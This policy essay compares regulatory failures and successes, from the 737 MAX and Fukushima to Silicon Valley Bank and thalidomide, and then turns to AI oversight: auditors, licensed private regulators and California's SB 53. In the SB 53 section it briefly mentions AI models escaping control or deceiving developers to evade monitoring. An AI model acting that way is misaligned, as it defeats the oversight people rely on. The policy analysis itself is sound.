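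The rules for modified aircraft made the danger harder to see. They focused the review on the parts Boeing had changed and any parts those changes affected. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and adding MCAS did not alter it, so it fell outside the review. Yet MCAS relied on that sensor, and a reviewer could discover this only by looking at how the whole aircraft worked.

Lack of understanding was probably the decisive failure before the first crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. An engineer who had followed the system through its changes could have asked what would happen if its one sensor failed. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked this in December 2015, but nobody passed the concern on to the agency.

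After the Indonesian crash, the FAA knew much more, and its failure was one of action. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded them only after the crash in Ethiopia.

### Structural secrecy

Information can also be lost when nobody is hiding it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this structural secrecy after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Organisations divide work among specialists, and each layer of managers receives a shorter account than the layer below, so the people who make the decision can lack what the specialists know even when everyone reports honestly.

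On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. NASA reviewed launches at four levels, and people at the higher levels heard mainly that conclusion. If each level passes on 70 per cent of the doubts it receives, only 24 per cent get past the fourth.

In 2003, foam from the fuel tank hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia at launch. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts that worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers refused. Two days later, engineers presented their analysis of the damage. The title of one slide suggested that the test data were reassuring, but its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The foam was therefore 640 times as large as anything the engineers had tested. Someone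 who read only the title would not have known this, and the senior managers heard only a spoken summary. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth.

Penalties for lying do little about this. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argues that the threat of punishment works on people who weigh the consequences of breaking a rule, but an organisation's structure and culture shape what its members regard as normal. Adding a safety body may not help much either. *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* attributes the weakness of NASA's safety regulators to the agency's autonomy and to its interdependence with them.

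MacKenzie's certainty trough concerns the confidence of people who have seen only a summary of the work. Structural secrecy explains how doubts get left out of that summary. Overseers can recover some of those doubts by talking to the people who did the work, but Boeing's procedures made that difficult. Employees who did certification work for the FAA had to try to settle problems inside the company first, and if they spoke to the agency's engineers, they had to submit a summary of the conversation.

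### Deference at the New York Fed

Before the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners inside the largest banks, where they could see far more than any investor. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to help find out why that had not been enough. The resulting confidential report, quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, described "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to press them to change. The examiners needed the bankers' cooperation and often thought they would get more of it by avoiding confrontation.

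That belief made some sense, because an examiner who needs a banker to explain a complicated portfolio has good reason to stay friendly. But the explanation doesn't help the public if the examiner never uses it to demand a change. Beim also found deference inside the New York Fed, where staff hesitated to give an opinion until they knew what their superiors thought.

The report suggests that oversight failed mainly because supervisors did not act. But its evidence came largely from interviews after the crisis, and people who have just watched banks fail may remember having more doubts than they had at the time. Some examiners may have missed the danger, as German supervisors may have when they approved banks' own risk models.

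### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors had criticised it in writing. The bank had invested technology companies' deposits in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year loses about a fifth of its value if the market rate rises to 4 per cent.

The bank's published accounts showed that at the end of 2022 it had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. Most of its deposits were uninsured. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the next day California's financial regulator closed the bank.

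The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision that April. It had issued 54 supervisory findings to the bank's parent company since 2019, each identifying a problem to correct, and it counted 31 still open at the end of 2022. That was triple the average for similar banks, according to CCUL, California's credit union league.

A count like this gives equal weight to a finding about paperwork and a finding about a bank's ability to survive a run. A finding also does not make a bank sell a bond or raise capital unless the supervisor enforces it. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the problems they did identify. They were preparing to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk when the bank failed.

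The main failure still seems to have been a lack of action, since the known problems were serious enough to justify forcing the bank to take less risk. Better understanding would mainly have shown supervisors how little time they had. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General seems to have thought they needed both better understanding and more action. Its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess future risks as well as financial indicators.

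The Fed's review also blamed a 2018 relaxation of the rules for medium-sized banks. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, published by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, disagrees and points instead to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises. Both explanations can be true, because rising rates caused the losses and stricter rules might have made the bank better able to bear them. But the Fed was investigating itself and found fault with a law rather than its own monetary policy, which is a reason for some caution about its findings.

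### Fukushima's dependent regulator

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, most of which stood 10 metres above the sea. The plant lost the power it needed to cool its reactors, and three of them melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated it, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

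*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but gave the company no specific instructions. The commission linked the regulators' lack of expertise to regulatory capture. Regulators left operators to apply some safety measures voluntarily and asked what the operators wanted before introducing new rules.

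NISA lacked some information too. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres, but it reported that figure to NISA only on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

The commission's conclusion, which beSpacific's *Report* reproduces, calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The decisive problem was probably NISA's lack of independent understanding, though the conclusion makes the accident sound like a failure to act. NISA relied on TEPCO to judge how likely such a tsunami was, and TEPCO would have had to pay for the protection, so NISA was badly placed to overrule it. Even with its own understanding of the risk, NISA would have needed enough independence from its ministry to act on it.

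The Onagawa nuclear plant had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi and was closer to the earthquake. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, and it shut down safely. People living near a Japanese nuclear plant depended on the judgement of the utility that built it.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey had worked at the FDA for a month when she received her first drug application, in September 1960. Richardson-Merrell wanted to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. The law at the time required evidence that a drug was safe and gave the FDA 60 days to review each application. If a reviewer told the company its application was incomplete, the company had to submit more data and the 60 days started again.

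Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete. She and two colleagues, a pharmacologist and a chemist, thought the studies of long-term toxicity were too short and the data on how the body absorbed and excreted the drug were inadequate. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* adds that she noticed anecdotal testimony in place of clinical data. A company executive pressed her with calls, letters and visits, but she refused to give way.

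Her earlier work had taught her what to look for. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, she had learned from research on malaria drugs that a mother and her unborn child may react differently to the same drug. At a medical journal she had learned which doctors kept putting their names to weak studies. In early 1961 she read that some people who took thalidomide for a long time had suffered nerve damage. She then asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, but it could not provide any.

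Thalidomide's German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. Richardson-Merrell had given the unapproved drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, which the law then allowed.

Kelsey did not know how thalidomide worked, and researchers did not identify the main protein it acts on until 2010. She also did not foresee the birth defects when she first objected. She refused approval because of "inadequate evidence", according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. The law made it easy to act on that judgement, since the company had to make its case and she only had to send the application back.

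Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide would have been just as sound if the drug had turned out to be harmless, but President Kennedy would not have given her a medal for it. A reviewer who was equally demanding about a good drug would have delayed treatment for people who needed it, and no inquiry would have identified them.

### What inquiries leave out

The cases compare as follows. The last column is a judgement, and the inquiries do not always make it themselves.

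| Case | Information the regulator had | What it understood | What it did | Decisive lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | False test results | Diesel emissions, but not that the cars were cheating | Certified the cars, then investigated after outsiders' tests | Information |
| 737 MAX before the first crash | Scattered and partly outdated documents | That MCAS existed, but not how powerful it had become | Delegated most of the work to Boeing | Understanding |
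| 737 MAX after the first crash | Evidence of what had gone wrong | That more crashes were likely without a fix | Let the aircraft keep flying | Action |
| New York Fed | Wide access to the banks | Probably a good deal | Rarely pressed for change | Action |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Accounts and examination results | Many of the weaknesses, but not their full extent | Issued findings without enforcing enough of them | Action |
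| Fukushima | A warning in 2006, but the highest estimate only in 2011 | Too little to challenge TEPCO | Left the decision to TEPCO | Understanding |
| Thalidomide | Weak studies | That they did not show the drug was safe | Refused approval | None |

Governments rarely investigate an approval that turned out well, so inquiries cannot show how often the same weaknesses do no harm. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the world's airlines had averaged only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that delegation is common practice among aviation regulators. Suppose 80 per cent of aircraft certifications involve fragmented documents, and this makes no difference to safety. If two of the certified aircraft later crash, there is a 64 per cent chance that both had fragmented documents, and investigators might then wrongly blame the fragmentation.

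Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported experiments in which people read about an unfamiliar historical conflict. Those who knew how it had ended thought that ending was more likely, and the facts pointing to it more relevant, than those who didn't know. In 2015, the people who read the email about whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor did not know which question would matter. The email looks like an obvious warning now, but the House committee found it among an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

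Comparisons with cases that went well can correct for some of this. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many open findings as its peers, which suggests that the count was informative. Many countries allowed the sale of the same drug that Kelsey kept off the American market, so the drug itself cannot explain the different outcomes. Vaughan has also studied air traffic control, calling it a "negative case" because it mostly gets things right (Vaughan 2024).

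Silicon Valley Bank's losses were in its published accounts and its supervisors had criticised it dozens of times, so neither disclosure nor expert examination guarantees that anyone will act. Kelsey's refusal shows that a regulator can make the right decision about a product without knowing how it works, provided she can tell good evidence from bad and the law lets her reject it. One case is enough to disprove a claim that something is always sufficient or always necessary, but seven judgements about six disasters and one success cannot establish whether information, understanding or action is most often missing.

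## Where the expertise can sit

Frances Kelsey and the two colleagues who reviewed thalidomide with her worked for the agency that had to decide whether to approve it. Other regimes get some of their expertise from outside the agency. Where experts work affects what they can see, and their incentives in reporting it depend on who pays them.

| Source of expertise | What it can see | Who usually pays | How it tends to fail |
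|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | Whatever the law lets the agency demand | Taxpayers, or firms through compulsory fees | Too few specialists, or knowledge that goes out of date |
| Inspectors resident at the firm | Daily work, records and conversations | The agency | They come to share the firm's view |
| Private auditors | What the firm opens to them | The firm they audit | They write a favourable report to keep the client |
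| Licensed private regulators | What firms must show them under contract | The firms they regulate | They compete by being lenient, and the government cannot tell |
| Outside researchers | Products on sale, published data and any access the firm allows | Universities, charities and governments | They lose access, or nobody has to act on their findings |
| AI tools used by the agency | As many records as the agency can supply | The agency | They miss faults that nobody has tested them on |

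### Specialists on public pay

An agency's own staff can use its legal powers to demand records and refuse permits, and the agency earns nothing from the product. But the agency has to compete with the industry for staff. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) reports that American patent examiners typically earn about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years. A patent lawyer at a private firm can start on as much as $160,000.

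The gap is wider in AI. The public bodies that examine AI models began small. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay senior researchers. When the European Commission set up its AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. All three bodies have taken on more work since they started.

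Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, argues that staff who oversee AI need both technical skill and an understanding of how the firms and industries that use AI operate. Few people have both, and AI developers also want to hire them.

### Inspectors at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at the country's nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, with at least two at each. They visit control rooms, review operators' logbooks and watch operators at work. An inspector who was in the control room can check the log against what they saw, unlike an official who reads it a month later.

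Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC tries to keep them from becoming too friendly with plant staff. The NRC says it discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, makes them disclose existing relationships and moves them after seven years at most. In a manual issued in June, the NRC (2026) tells them to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. They must also vary their night and weekend visits so that nobody can predict them.

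If an inspector needs two years to learn a plant, a seven-year posting leaves five years of fully informed inspection, while a three-year posting leaves one. The NRC (1997) was weighing objectivity against continuity of expertise in the 1990s, when its resident inspectors had become less experienced on average and more of them were leaving each year.

Inspectors can also be stationed at a plant without seeing the part that is failing. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel over several years, leaving only a thin inner lining. Workers found the hole in 2002. The NRC had resident inspectors there throughout, but nobody could enter that area while the reactor was running.

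On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for a leaner inspection programme. Together with changes made in 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, it will cut baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cites better industry performance, advances in technology, and direction from Congress and the president. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the NRC dropped five of the resident inspectors' procedures, which had found few problems, and moved their most important parts into others. The number of problems a procedure finds doesn't show whether it is a waste of time or whether it finds little because operators know an inspector will look.

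The largest American banks also have teams of government examiners who work largely on site. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises research which found that supervisors' ratings reflect both public data and information that examiners add and the public does not have. On-site examinations and proximity to the bank make the ratings more informative.

A large team of examiners can still miss a serious risk. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. The bank's main federal supervisor had about 65 examiners on site, but a Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio out of some of its regular reports to them.

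The New York Fed's examiners had wide access too, and deferred to the banks. Banks complain instead that examiners interfere too much. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for the largest banks, says that more than 5,000 examiners now exercise "operational control" over them, according to American Affairs. The institute has an interest in lighter supervision, but the danger is real, because an examiner who has helped shape a bank's decisions may be slow to admit that they were bad. The same could happen to the government evaluators whom the draft SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies.

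### The next job

Officials may also go easy on a firm because they hope to work for it, a concern known as the revolving door. But a firm might instead want to hire someone who has proved skilful and tough, and the evidence supports both possibilities.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. They found no general sign that lawyers who later joined private law firms had been lenient. The working version of the study, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, gives the size of the effects. It measured toughness by the damages won, whether prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

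SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28 per cent higher in cases handled by lawyers who later joined a firm in the top quarter for such work than in cases handled by those who joined a typical firm. Some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

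The study covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it could not detect a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer. An investigator at a watchdog group, quoted in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) still called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

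Patent examiners provide a clearer test because the patent office assigns applications to them more or less at random within each technical field. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied more than a million applications and found that examiners who left for private practice had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. They had also been more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their future employers, where they might have hoped to work. Patents granted to a future employer received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests they were of lower quality.

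Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, looked for the same motive across the American government. Federal officials paid above a certain salary, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their old agency on its business for a year after leaving. In 33 agencies, unusually many staff earned just under the limit. On average, 49 per cent of staff in these agencies responded to the incentive, giving up about $6,400 a year to avoid the restriction. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its staff began clustering just under the limit in 2014. Once the restriction applied, SEC lawyers above the limit brought more enforcement actions.

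That result seems to conflict with the finding that SEC lawyers who later moved to private practice were tough. But the two studies cover different years, and a lawyer can bring fewer cases and still fight hard in each. Litigation is also public, so future employers can see and admire a lawyer's toughness, whereas few people would notice that a patent examiner had been generous.

Senior officials may respond differently again. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that agency heads who worked in the private sector both before and after their government post enforced rules more strictly than other heads. Investors in European banks seem to expect former bankers to be less strict. Bank shares rose when a national supervisor appointed a former banker to its board, and *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (2023) attributes the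 rise more to the appointee's closeness to the banks than to their expertise.

Barring regulators from later taking industry jobs would make recruitment harder. According to a paper described by Legal History Blog (2023), early American bank supervisors attracted competent staff at low pay because a job in banking might follow. In a simulation by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, extending the one-year restriction to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 per cent. Doubling the chance of catching lenient officials would halve leniency, though 4.1 per cent fewer people would want to work for the government. An agency worried that future jobs influence its staff would therefore do better to check their work than to lengthen the restriction.

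### The Gujarat experiment

Checking had a large effect on private auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit with pollution measurements from three seasons. Plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

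For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

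To check whether auditors under the old system reported honestly, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that still used it. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had put 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, while the engineers' readings put 19 per cent there.

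Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 per cent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants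 far above the limit.

The size of the average reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of the top 1 per cent lowers the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

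The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests it had some effect of its own. But the researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. Random assignment does little good if auditors can still take bribes without anyone checking their readings. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment and checks on auditors' accuracy compulsory, as J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports.

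### Auditors for AI

Auditing is becoming a profession in AI too. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). If developers choose and pay their auditors, they will give them the same reason to please their clients as the auditors in Gujarat had.

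Lawmakers could copy random assignment and central payment fairly easily, but repeat measurements would be harder to copy. Two engineers who sample the same outlet with the same equipment should get similar results, so a large difference suggests that one of them was careless or dishonest. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI auditors have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so two who disagree about a model may simply have used different methods.

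In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic would give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams and let them publish their findings, but could remove material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also warned that auditors who had a desk at the company and were invited to Friday drinks would make friends there and find it hard to criticise them. An AI company could adopt the NRC's rules on socialising and rotation, which address this problem.

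Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. This requirement may be too strict, since interactional expertise is enough for most of an auditor's work other than rerunning tests.

Outside researchers do not rely on fees from developers, but they often need a developer's permission to study its systems. This spring four AI companies gave METR, an independent evaluator, a month's access to unreleased models, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. A company that gives access voluntarily can refuse it next time. Researchers can avoid needing permission by studying products on sale, as West Virginia University did with Volkswagen's cars, but by then the public is already exposed to any fault they find.

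### Regulatory markets

Private experts could also do more than audit. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI. They think governments cannot write technical rules fast enough, and that leaving the rules to industry lets unelected people make political choices. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. It would work as follows:

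1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. The law requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Companies can choose between regulators on cost and efficiency, and can switch.
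4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. It may also build new technology, such as software that looks for dangerous driving in a robotaxi company's data.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Competition is supposed to attract investment in better and cheaper methods of oversight. A private regulator licensed by several countries could also spare companies from dealing with a different system in each one.

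Without the last step, private regulators could win business by being lenient. An AI company has reason to choose the regulator that asks least of it, just as plants in Gujarat looked for lenient auditors. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need enough technical expertise to evaluate the private regulators, and would have to make the threat of losing a licence credible.

A government overseeing private regulators needs more expertise when failures are rare. It can compare crash rates without understanding how each regulator works, because crashes are common, but catastrophes are too rare to compare this way. Suppose two private regulators each oversee five AI developers, and each developer has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe under the careful regulator and a 1 per cent chance under the careless one. The careless regulator would still have about a 60 per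 cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. To tell the two apart before a catastrophe happens, officials have to judge their methods.

In Hadfield and Clark's own example, the government would license companies that try to get dangerous answers out of models, to reduce the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon. An expert group would decide whether an applicant's testing justified "high confidence" that a model was safe, and would keep re-examining the companies it had licensed. These experts would need to know a lot about both biology and AI. The government might need fewer of them than if it tested every model itself, but it would still need some.

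### A new agency or an independent standard

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for technology. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. They argue that governments have spent decades stretching old laws to cover new technologies, and that each improvised fix makes the next one harder.

They also reject a popular alternative, an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the SEC supervises its work. An AI body with neither would be weaker. This is a good argument against relying on an industry body alone, but a weaker one for giving a single new agency so many jobs. An agency that also handles competition and privacy may find it harder to become expert in AI safety.

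Gadinis objects that an American AI agency could not be independent, because every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. The president could dismiss the head of an AI agency at will. Gadinis instead proposes that an independent board write a standard for AI developers and that auditors check whether each developer meets it.

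The model is international accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee, which wrote the first international standards and for decades worked much like a club. A new board replaced it in 2001. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to firms, and a foundation paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments, its only power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

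Such a board would be harder for one president to control, but the history of the international accounting board shows why it would need a capable public regulator. According to Gadinis, the accounting committee reformed because the SEC refused to recognise its standards until it did. Accounting standards and private auditors did not prevent the Enron scandal, and Congress responded by creating a public board to oversee auditors. The international board took 28 years to become independent of the profession, and accountants began with much more agreement about what to measure.

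The White House can intervene even without an expert agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. If an expert agency had to publish its reasons, courts and outside researchers could at least examine them. The agency could also use an independent board's standard, provided its own staff could judge whether the standard was strict enough.

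### AI tools for the regulator

In 2014 Andrew Haldane, who had argued for simple financial rules, described his dream of officials tracking the world's flow of funds on a bank of monitors in close to real time. Hadfield and Clark think overseeing AI will almost certainly require AI, because the technology is so fast and complex. A regulator with few specialists could use AI to search millions of records or look for contradictions in a safety case. But the regulator may not understand this tool any better than the models it regulates.

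A regulator does not need to understand a tool if its staff can check the tool's results. When a tool flags a conflict between page 40 and page 900 of a safety case, an examiner can read both pages. If it finds an input that makes a model give dangerous instructions, an examiner can enter that input again. But an examiner cannot check a safety score of 92 out of 100 that comes without supporting evidence.

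Suppose a firm submits 1,000 claims, of which ten are false. A tool flags nine of the false ones and also 5 per cent of the true ones, or about 50. Staff now have to investigate 59 claims instead of 1,000, and they don't need to know how the tool chose them. But the tool missed one false claim, and if staff checked 100 of the unflagged claims at random, they would have only about an 11 per cent chance of finding it.

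An agency can estimate how many faults a tool misses by giving it submissions with known faults, as it might test a human reviewer. If the tool finds 45 of 50 planted faults, its true success rate on faults of that kind is probably between 79 and 96 per cent. The result may not hold in other conditions, and the agency can only plant faults that its staff have thought of.

Firms may also adapt. If a firm can buy the tool the agency uses, it can rewrite a false claim until the tool stops flagging it. If each version independently has a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten versions gets through. The agency should therefore keep some of its tools and tests secret and change them often.

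An AI review tool may share blind spots with the system it reviews if both come from the same developer or learned from similar data. Using tools from several developers would help, but their errors might still be correlated. Some of the agency's staff should also keep examining a few submissions without AI, or they may lose the skill to notice when a tool has stopped working.

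## AI laws that rest on disclosure

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main AI safety law. It needs few experts in government because it relies mostly on what companies disclose. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited some releases, required audits and set up a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). SB 53, which he signed a year later, does none of those things. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

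### What California requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later training counts toward the total, so the law covers a company that takes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and trains it further with another 3 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Many of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

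The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Because the harm has to come from one incident, 1,000 unconnected thefts of $2 million each would not count, although they would total $2 billion.

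| What the company provides | Which companies | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | The public | At least one review a year, and any material change within 30 days |
| A report on each new model | All frontier developers, though only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The public | By the time of release |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
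| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it uses outside evaluators. SB 53 leaves the content to the company, which sets its own danger thresholds and tests and can change them. A company could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new one on 10 March and publish its reasons for the change as late as 31 March.

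Under the revenue test, a start-up with billions of dollars of investment but little revenue could release a model as powerful as any on the market, yet would have to publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Developers have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. They also have to report any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If an AI system broke into another company's computers and did $100 million of damage, but hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer, the developer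 would probably not have to report it.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, must review the incident reports that companies send. It keeps those reports confidential, along with summaries of companies' assessments of their own use of their models. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late amendments. SB 53 therefore uses tiered disclosure, but the confidential tier is limited, because on internal use the office gets the company's summary and not the data behind it.

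Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years, but the Act does not require them to send it to anyone.

The Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting concerns, or use contracts to silence them. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk makes its activities a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal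 channel and tell the person who made the report every month what they have done about it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The new protection doesn't cover employees who report to journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation to any government agency. Late amendments also removed contractors from the new protection.

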